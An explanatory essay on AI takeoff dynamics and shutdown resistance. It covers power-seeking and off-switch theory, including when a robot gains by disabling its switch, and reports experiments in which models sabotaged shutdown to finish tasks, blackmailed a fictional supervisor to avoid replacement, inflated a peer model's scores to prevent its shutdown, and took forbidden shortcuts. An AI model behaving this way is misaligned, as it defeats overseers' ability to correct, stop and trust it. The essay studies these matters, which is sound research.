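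Even if researchers and chips are complements, research could still speed up a great deal before reaching a ceiling. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates that with σ at about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster, so a year's progress at the present pace would take about 12 days. Whitfill and Wu would not call this an explosion, because they reserve the word for growth that keeps accelerating. The ceiling depends heavily on σ, so knowing only that σ is below 1 doesn't settle how much research could speed up. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, the ceiling is 32 times the present pace at a σ of 0.83 but only twice at 0.5.

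### How long each round takes

In the example where r is 1.5, the equation makes efficiency infinite after about 3.6 years, a little over four months after the pace reaches ten times its starting level. Mathematicians call this a vertical asymptote or a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects infinite efficiency, but he wanted to know which features of the equation produce it.

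His first finding is that growth can be faster than exponential and never reach an asymptote. Take the equation

dA/dt = A log A

Its solution is A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting level. The exponent grows exponentially, so A eventually overtakes any ordinary exponential but is still finite on every future date. Research could follow this pattern if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. Only a narrow range of equations like this one produces such growth. Replacing A log A with A^1.001 brings the asymptote back.

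The zone becomes much wider once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. The original equation treats progress as continuous, as if every small gain went straight back into research. But a company has to design, train and test a better system before that system can contribute. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total gain by that date is also finite, however large the individual gains are.

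To reach an asymptote, the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ord borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If the first round takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. But if the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year, and so on, their total length has no limit, and there is no asymptote even though the rounds keep getting shorter.

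Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall close to zero. Some loops are already quick. An agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds, for example. But he argues that the quick loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI system better at research, and that they would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

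The worked example reaches this limit early. Once the pace has risen tenfold, efficiency doubles every 23 days. With training runs of three months or more, efficiency would have to double nearly four times during a single run. Those gains would all have to come from changes that don't require training a new model from scratch.

Chan and colleagues suggest two ways this might work. The company could keep improving an existing model through post-training, or it could find more efficient training methods, so that a shorter run produced an equally good model. They don't know how much either would help.

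Ord considers it plausible that an explosion would pass through several phases. Progress would start out exponential at human speed, then grow faster than exponentially while automation shortened each round. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, progress would become exponential again at a much higher rate, and eventually it would level off.

Progress could be dangerously fast even without a singularity. If each generation took three months and was ten times as efficient as the last, the company would improve its software 10,000-fold in a year. Ord adds that if research sped up tenfold and then stayed at that pace, it would produce a decade's progress every year.

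Ord's analysis also implies that a few years of measured r, whether above or below 1, can't settle whether growth has an asymptote, because that depends on the whole future path of the process. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times as well.

### How many researchers can work at once

Duplication, which λ measures, makes each additional researcher less useful, but it doesn't limit how fast progress can go. With enough researchers, the equation allows a company to double its efficiency in ten minutes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, install them and test them, usually several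 times.

AI research has similar constraints. Many of the calculations in a training run can't start until earlier ones finish, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily make each run faster. A million AI researchers would also have to divide the work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. Trammell proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for coordinating them. Anthropic's agent teams are an early example of this technology, which improves over time as other technologies do.

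If it improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual condition on r still applies. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but still faster than AI technology in general, an explosion happens later. If it only keeps up with AI technology in general, automation may raise the growth rate once without raising it indefinitely.

Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything their colleagues know. That could bring a large one-time gain when AI first takes over research. But copies of one model tend to share biases, which is close to Lambert's objection that they propose similar ideas. Trammell thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

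Researchers have barely studied how quickly tools for coordinating AI agents improve. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, and recording the group size at which adding agents stops helping. An AI company could run this test fairly cheaply, and it would show how much that size changes as coordination tools improve.

### Tasks that are hard to automate

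All these calculations assume that AI does the entire job. If people still had to do 5% of the work, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of 20, even if AI did its share instantly. The best reply is that AI systems might keep taking over the remaining tasks. That would keep raising the limit, so progress could accelerate without AI ever doing everything.

Tadepalli turns this reply into a model with two requirements for continued acceleration. AI systems must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough (capability) and get cheaper to run quickly enough (efficiency). Neither can make up for a shortage of the other. If AI gets cheaper but can't take over new tasks, the tasks left to people slow the work. If it takes over new tasks but gets no cheaper, the company has to spread a fixed number of AI researchers over more and more tasks.

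The distinction also corrects an odd feature of the original equation, which treats enough weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does.

Each requirement has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, r is the 1.07 in the table of estimates. To estimate r for capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of this growth that came from extra computing power, Tadepalli gets 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

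Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs, and both requirements held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs come from noisy historical data and the ranges were meant to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two requirements in 80% of the simulations, which suggests that the cost of running AI researchers is a more likely obstacle than the tasks they can't do. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

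This result depends heavily on the assumption that a task's length determines how hard it is. In Tadepalli's model, an AI system can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at judgement, which short tasks can also require. Choosing a hypothesis, for example, can take a person just an afternoon. If research judgement improves more slowly than time horizons, the share of work that needs people could stop shrinking while METR's measure continues to rise. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so it can't show whether the shortages that Whitfill and Wu describe would stop an explosion.

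The feedback loop could also extend beyond AI software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which progress in one area of research helps other areas, and a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, having AI do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors was enough to produce a singularity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate did not prevent it, as long as automation advanced fast enough. But Ord's objection to singularities applies here too, since factories and laboratories take much longer than software to complete a round of improvement.

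The agreement among these papers is less independent than their number suggests. Davidson also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, and Whitfill helped produce estimates of both r and σ.

### Data and the room left for improvement

A shortage of training data could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. People may struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

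In coding and mathematics, developers have partly escaped this limit through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. AI research offers similar feedback, since an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. Progress in biology might have to wait for slower, more expensive experiments. A shortage of data might therefore do little to stop AI systems from improving at AI research, but leave them much weaker in other fields. Ord makes the related point that a score such as the time horizon could in theory rise without limit while a system still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

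Software must also run out of improvements eventually. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models this by making research less productive as software approaches its limits, which slows progress. An r above 1 today therefore describes only the start of the process. In the worked example, the company needs a 10,000-fold improvement before its pace rises tenfold. If the best possible software were only 1,000 times as efficient as today's, the company would never reach that pace. Chan and colleagues' calculation requires only a 370-fold improvement, but they say it is uncertain how far AI can progress before it reaches computational and physical limits.

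In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two researchers at METR and seven other economists considered many of the same obstacles. They list shortages of data, experiments and computing power among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, along with the possibility that AI systems gain abilities useful only for R&D. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their numerical estimates "very loose", and better ones would need figures that only the companies have.

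## Why a system with a goal might resist being switched off

Automated research would be much less dangerous, however fast it went, if people could always stop the systems doing it. According to the argument from instrumental convergence, a system might resist being switched off because staying in operation would help it achieve almost any goal. Owning the computers it runs on may therefore not be enough to guarantee that people can stop it. Researchers have since turned parts of this argument into theorems. Critics mostly accept the mathematics but doubt that the assumptions fit the systems companies build.

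### The argument in steps

Omohundro and Bostrom put the argument differently, but both rely on roughly this reasoning:

1. A capable system has a goal and takes the actions it expects to serve that goal best.
2. The goal extends into the future, so there will be more to do for it later.
3. The system can do more for the goal while it is running than after someone has switched it off.
4. The system can work this out, and can find actions that make shutdown less likely.
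5. It will therefore take such actions, unless it has a stronger reason not to.

In his 2008 talk, Omohundro did not limit his argument to particular goals or designs. He expected self-improvement to push any sufficiently powerful system towards pursuing a goal consistently, for a reason drawn from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting time and energy. A system that examined its own workings would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies. It would end up behaving as if it scored every outcome and chose the action with the best probability-weighted average score, which is called maximising expected utility. He thought that his chess robot would also try to copy itself to other machines and steal resources, unless people designed it very carefully.

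Bostrom made a more guarded claim: under a fairly wide range of conditions, agents that place no value on their own survival would still care about it "to some degree" as a means to something else. He also thought that keeping the same goal could matter more to a software agent than surviving. A program with many copies can still pursue its goal when one of them stops, but if someone changes that goal, nothing may be left to pursue the old one. Such a system might allow a shutdown but resist retraining.

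Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If so, a system clever enough to evade shutdown would not necessarily be wise enough to accept it. The thesis concerns what is possible, so it cannot show which goals a company's training is likely to produce.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presents the first formal theory of this tendency. It uses a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

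A small example shows how the argument works. An agent has to settle permanently in one of three states: shutdown, room A or room B. The states are worth 3, 2 and 1, in some order. There are six ways to assign these values, and shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them, so in the other four the agent does better by staying on. With 99 rooms, shutdown would be the best choice in only 1% of the possible assignments.

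Turner and colleagues prove a version of this for far more complicated worlds, including ones that involve chance. Their shutdown result covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. However the rewards are assigned, at least as many rearrangements of them favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutdown. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where a dead player can do nothing more, while a living player can still reach thousands of situations. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding immediate death, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

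Turner and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Real systems rarely act optimally and usually see only part of their surroundings. "Most" also means most rearrangements of a reward function, with each counted equally, whereas designers try to choose good reward functions. Turner and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting what agents will do by counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If sophisticated agents would go, developers have an easy way to make them harmless.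 If they would instead see that Dreamland is practically the same as being off and avoid it, the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do.

He also doubts that an agent could easily have ended up with a rearranged version of its reward function. If a person would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, the values she assigns to the two acts could be swapped mathematically. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more arrangements that favour a crime, but hardly makes this person more likely to commit one.

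In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to connect the theorems to training. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour during training. Under this assumption, training gives no information about how the agent values situations it has never met, so in a new situation with many alternatives to shutdown, it will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible for modern models because they learn general concepts. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

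This is a strong objection to treating the share of reward functions as a probability. The theorems still establish that competence alone does not make a system willing to shut down. Its goal or training has to produce that willingness.

### A useful agent and its shutdown button

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) starts from an agent's preferences instead of counting reward functions. Thornley notes that readers who dislike saying that a machine "wants" things can take this to mean that the machine acts as if it wants them. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The chance of a press might be, for example, 50%, 10% and 90% respectively.

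His First Theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on which other options are available.
- It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tried to interfere with the button, only about what else happens.
- Moving probability between two equally good prospects makes no difference to it.
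- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of whichever prospect it likes better.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what would happen without a press, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what would happen after one. Causing a press is also a problem, because an assistant that keeps getting itself switched off is of little use.

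An agent that didn't care whether it was shut down would avoid both problems, but Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will seldom be so indifferent. In his example, an agent whose job is to discover facts has to prefer more facts to fewer when two runs are equally long. If a short run and a long run can each yield between zero and five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can be indifferent about at most six of these pairs, so in at least 30 it prefers either the short run or the long one. For instance, if it were indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long one, it would have to prefer four facts in the long run to three in the short one.

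The Third Theorem concerns patient agents, which will accept a worse result today for a better one tomorrow. In some cases, such an agent will also accept a worse result today to influence whether someone presses the shutdown button tomorrow. The more patient the agent is, the worse the result it will accept today, and patience helps make an agent useful for long projects.

Thorstad replies that these theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it on the ground, but drops it when told to. An artificial agent's preferences could also change when it is asked to stop, for two reasons. First, the request is evidence that carrying on may do harm. Second, an agent that cares about people's wishes would not be neutral about defying a request. The second reason conflicts directly with Thornley's third condition.

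Thornley considered training agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. He worries that "interfering with the button" is a complicated idea, since an agent could interfere by making threats or promises or by copying itself to other servers, as well as by cutting wires. Developers have so little ability to explain or predict what AI systems do that they could hardly be confident the dislike was general and strong enough to hold in every likely situation.

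The two philosophers want partly different things. Thorstad wants evidence that agents would defy an urgent request to stop when the result would be a catastrophe, while Thornley wants assurance that they would not. An agent trained on many examples of stopping when asked might well satisfy Thorstad but not Thornley.

### The off-switch game

In some simple cases, it is possible to work out exactly how much a request to stop should influence an agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

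In this example, the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while shutdown is worth 0. The robot's choices then have these expected values:

- **Acting at once:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- **Deferring to a perfect judge:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops every harmful action.
- **Deferring to a human who errs 40% of the time:** 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2. The human wrongly blocks some good actions and wrongly allows some bad ones.

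If the human always judges correctly, the robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone. It does not need to value obedience to do this, because the human's decision gives it useful information. If the human errs 40% of the time, deferring and acting are worth the same to the robot. If the human errs more often, the robot does better by bypassing the switch.

The more confident the robot is, the fewer human errors it takes to reach this point:

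| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate above which the robot bypasses the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In this example, the robot defers only while the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gains by disabling the switch if there is any chance the human will make a mistake. If the human errs 1% of the time, deferring is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 10.

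Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and its gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and E[π′] measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow an action increases with the action's value. Greater uncertainty about that value (σ²) gives the robot more reason to defer, provided that the human is more likely to allow better actions. The more strongly the robot expects the action to be good or bad (|μ|), the more value it expects to lose if the human overrules it.

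A robot should sometimes ignore the human. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not let the child switch it off. But this is dangerous if the robot's confidence is misplaced, because it will then override someone who is right. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, when the human has limited reasoning ability, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

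Thorstad's first reason has limits, because an agent that treats a request purely as evidence will ignore it once it trusts its own judgement more than the person's. That could happen as AI systems do work that fewer people understand, since people would make more mistakes in judging it. His other reason, respect for people's wishes, does not depend on who is more likely to be right.

Designers could make a robot less certain about what the human wants than the evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that its usefulness falls faster as uncertainty increases when it has more actions to choose from. In their game, the robot can learn more about what the human wants only from the human's decision about whether to switch it off. If it could learn this some other way, it might disable the switch, find out what the human wants, and then decide for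 itself.

### Why resisting shutdown is not yet a catastrophe

Even a sound argument for shutdown resistance would leave a large gap before the conclusion that AI systems would disempower humanity. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help an agent to achieve many different goals.
- Many agents would in fact pursue power.
- Many would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

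He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the law. Hardly anyone seeks to rule the world, and most people would not enjoy ruling it.

An AI system could have several goals, some of which conflict with staying on. Thorstad points out that if one of them is to respect human wishes, the system might still accept being switched off, even if staying on would help it achieve the others. A catastrophe would also make many goals impossible to achieve. An agent whose goal is to serve customers, for example, would fail if there were none left. The argument for catastrophe therefore has to assume either that agents care nothing for human welfare or that their other goals can outweigh it. Small faults in a system's goals would not be enough to cause a catastrophe. A system that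 placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous.

Defenders can answer that even a modest goal may have large consequences if nothing restrains the agent pursuing it. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more and more resources to check that there are 32, as long as each check slightly raised its confidence and did not use up anything else it cared about. This example supports the argument only for agents that care about nothing else, and Thorstad wants defenders to justify assuming that agents would be like this.

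Thorstad thinks the breadth of language models' training makes such narrow goals unlikely. He asked GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research if it were a superintelligence told to cure the disease as fast as possible. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that models understand what people mean by such an instruction, but a model can understand a value without acting on it. In the tests in *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents sometimes promised to take a step towards their own shutdown or replacement and never took it.

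The philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked how much of the instrumental convergence thesis follows from weak assumptions about what agents desire. According to Thorstad, Gallow found that very few goals are convergent under such assumptions, although agents may tend to keep their options open. Since shutdown removes nearly every option, this gives some support to the view that many agents would avoid it. But Gallow argues that disempowering humanity may also reduce an agent's options, because it could leave fewer agents to interact with. His work therefore supports the claim that agents would avoid shutdown more than the claim that they would try to take over.

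### Designs that accept shutdown

Researchers have proposed several ways to remove the incentive to resist. One is to make the agent indifferent by adjusting its scores so that it expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. Thornley sees some promise in this but notes that Soares and colleagues had already found ways such agents could fail to shut down as intended. An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the button working.

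Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how an agent that people often interrupt might learn to avoid interruptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe Orseau and Armstrong's finding that, with some learning methods and limits on how often people interrupt, the agent can learn the same behaviour as if nobody had interfered.

Thornley prefers to drop an assumption behind his Second Theorem, that the agent can rank every pair of prospects or judge them equally good. The agent would compare runs of the same length but have no preference between a short run and a long one, even if the long one were improved. It could then care about doing good work while it runs without caring how long it runs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences like these with uncertainty about what people want and non-Archimedean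 utility, which allows one consideration to outrank any amount of another. The aim is to ensure that blocking a shutdown instruction is never the agent's best option.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents using Thornley's approach in small grid worlds, where they could collect coins and press a button to postpone the end of the game. The training rewarded the agents for collecting coins effectively in whatever time they had, and for not favouring longer or shorter games. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

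Thorstad objects that making an agent neutral about how long a game lasts can greatly reduce its performance. In one grid, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collect more coins. A perfectly neutral agent ends half its games early, and would still do so if the longer game offered a thousand times as many coins. Thorstad calls the performance that developers give up for safety a "safety tax", and doubts that it is worth accepting without better evidence that catastrophic shutdown resistance is likely.

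Outside a grid world, how much usefulness an agent would lose by being neutral about how long it runs depends on who decides the length of the run. If a person can extend a run whenever more time would help, the loss may be small. It would be much larger for an agent that had to keep itself running through months of unsupervised work, and that is also the kind of agent people would most want to be sure they could stop.

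### Whether training gives models such goals

All these arguments assume an agent that consistently pursues a goal, but developers do not write a goal into a language model. Reinforcement learning might produce a model that pursues a high score, one that pursues the task itself, or one with useful habits and no overall goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Alexander Turner, who led the work on "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power", has himself argued that reward is not what trained policies optimise. If he is right, results about reward functions do not apply directly to trained models.

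Training can still produce goals that nobody intended. In an experiment Thorstad describes, an agent learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The agent was very simple, and Thorstad doubts that a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge would make the same mistake.

Developers can also reward the wrong thing. Another of Thorstad's examples is an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Thorstad expects language models to exploit such mistakes much less, because they better understand what people want. In 2008, Omohundro described an extreme case in which a chess robot, whose goal is to raise its internal count of games won, could increase the count without playing.

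A model that pursued its score would fit the first step of the argument better than a model with only a collection of habits, but it would not necessarily resist shutdown. An early shutdown would deprive it of reward if the grader rewards finished work, but a grader that rewards stopping on request would give it a reason to stop. Its goal may also extend only to the end of the current task, which would give it little reason to protect its long-term future, though the goal could extend further as developers train models on longer projects. A model that stops only because stopping scores well might also behave differently when it expects not to be graded.

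## What the shutdown experiments found

Researchers cannot yet reliably determine a trained model's goals, so they put models in situations where following instructions leads to their shutdown and count how often they comply. Since 2025, results have ranged from no resistance to resistance in more than 90% of runs, sometimes for the same model. The main dispute is over why models resist. They may misunderstand conflicting instructions, put their task ahead of a request to stop, or act to protect themselves.

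### Maths problems with a shutdown warning

The most discussed experiment comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI. In Thorstad's account, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems. The models ran a command to get each problem, and partway through, a message warned them that running it again would shut them down. The researchers counted it as resistance if a model still managed to answer later problems.

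The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. But nobody had told them to allow it, so these figures show only that they kept working on their task. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction made clear that shutdown came before the current task, and its resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

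Thorstad argues that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread shutdown resistance. He also points out that the experiment covers a single task, and that continuing it would harm nobody. This limits what the experiment can show about catastrophes. A model that needs such emphatic wording before it will stop is still a problem for its developer.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda report a similar experiment, mainly on Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each version 1,000 times:

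| What the user told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if a warning appeared | 84% |
| That shutdown came before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |

Their standard was stricter than Palisade's. They counted any response other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around first or tried to hand in the answers it already had.

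The model's written reasoning suggested confusion. When it was told to allow a shutdown and didn't, it wrote that it needed to finish the maths or at least save its progress. In 89% of these failures, it also wrote about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking a key will end the game early may assume that getting the key anyway is the challenge.

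The clearest instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini. All three models complied every time when the request to shut down came only after they had submitted their answers. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does. They see the resistance more as a risk of accidents than as evidence that models are pursuing their own goals.

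The case for confusion is strong, but the test in which the model expected to be replaced is weaker evidence than it appears. The model had also received the clearest instructions, so the test shows only that those instructions outweighed any tendency to protect itself. It doesn't show whether the threat of replacement would matter if the instructions were ambiguous. According to Zhang and colleagues, Schlatter's team found that telling a model it would never run again modestly increased sabotage in models that already resisted. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which would matter to a company running millions of agent sessions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

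### Resistance for the sake of a task

One commenter on the post objected that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. The commenter argued that instrumental convergence does not require a survival drive, and that it predicts a model would avoid shutdown to finish its maths. In the commenter's view, the clearer instructions worked because current models give even more weight to explicit instructions, but developers can't list every harmful shortcut in advance. A rule about shutdown would not stop a model from reporting its user to the government, for example. The commenter also expected instrumental reasoning to become more influential as developers train models on longer tasks.

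One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow form of instrumental convergence from a general one. In the narrow form, a model avoids shutdown because stopping would interrupt the task it has just been given. In the general form, training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The researcher thought that the maths experiment fitted the narrow form and was no evidence for the general one. A model whose goals come from its instructions is a powerful and dangerous tool, but a developer can add a standing rule that stopping always takes priority. Such a rule may fail if the model has lasting goals of its own.

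The reader answered that the danger would be much the same if a model, whatever its goal, worked out anew in each session that staying on was useful. So the two sides disagreed about whether a plain-language rule can reliably constrain a capable system. In Palisade's experiment, Grok 4 usually broke the two milder versions of such a rule but almost always followed the strongest. This gives each side some support, since the rule can work but its effect depends heavily on the wording.

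Another reader suggested giving a model a goal through training instead of instructions, to see whether it would resist shutdown. One of the researchers expected it to resist more. Such an experiment would be a more direct test of the danger theorists describe, because an instruction may not override a goal learned in training.

### Blackmail and the protection of other models

After Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor, Aengus Lynch and colleagues extended the test to 16 models. Willison quotes their finding that models from every developer sometimes behaved maliciously when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

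Fortune also describes a more extreme scenario, in which models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Anthropic called that set-up "extremely contrived". The blackmail scenario was artificial too, because it left models with so few options. It can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often the model would do so in ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate was 55.1% when it described the events as real, against 6.5% when it described them as an evaluation.

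Anthropic then changed its safety training, and its *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude models have never blackmailed anyone in this test since Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came mostly from pretraining. Post-training had failed to remove it because most of the safety training was ordinary chats in which the model had no tools.

In one Anthropic experiment, training a model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios very close to the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about values and ethics, misbehaviour fell to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas. The result from the dilemmas is better evidence of a real change, because a model trained on close copies of a test may learn only to pass it. Claude Sonnet 4.5,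 for example, had a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios close to the test, but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

Models may also protect one another. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a study by Dawn Song and others at two University of California campuses. They asked seven leading models to grade another model's work or manage the files that held its weights, when doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. All seven sometimes protected the other model, for example by inflating its scores. Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of working well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to take part and argued that the other model deserved an appeals process.

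Google DeepMind had reported earlier that month that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless their instructions stressed the importance of the goal. Song told Kahn that her team's instructions did not stress the goal, so that emphasis can't explain their results. The mere presence of another model also had a large effect. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in 31% of trials when it had information about another model and in 1% when it did not.

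Having a colleague does not obviously make a model's task more urgent or give it more to lose from its own shutdown. The model may have been acting out a familiar story about loyalty. The researchers do not know which explanation is right, but the possible explanations they list include role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overgeneralised idea of harm, and a genuine motive to preserve AI systems.

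### How often agents disobey in ordinary work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to remove drama and ambiguity from the tests. They built seven realistic computing tasks, such as saving the progress of an AI training run before a cost-control system ends it. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. Some shortcuts interfered with shutdown controls, while others took resources from another team or account, so the results cover more than shutdown resistance.

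Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The researchers also changed one condition at a time to see what made the behaviour more common. Each of these versions had 210 runs:

| Version of the tasks | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure works | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut forbidden, success is critical | 1.9% |
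| Shortcut forbidden, success is critical and the agent faces permanent termination | 1.4% |
| Shortcut allowed | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but no use for the task | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 17.6% |

Agents used the shortcut far more when it was useful, and most of all when they could not finish the task without it. The test detected no effect from the threat of termination, but it could have missed a small one, since agents took the shortcut in only three or four runs of each version, with or without the threat. Most of the shortcuts also helped complete a task rather than keep the agent running.

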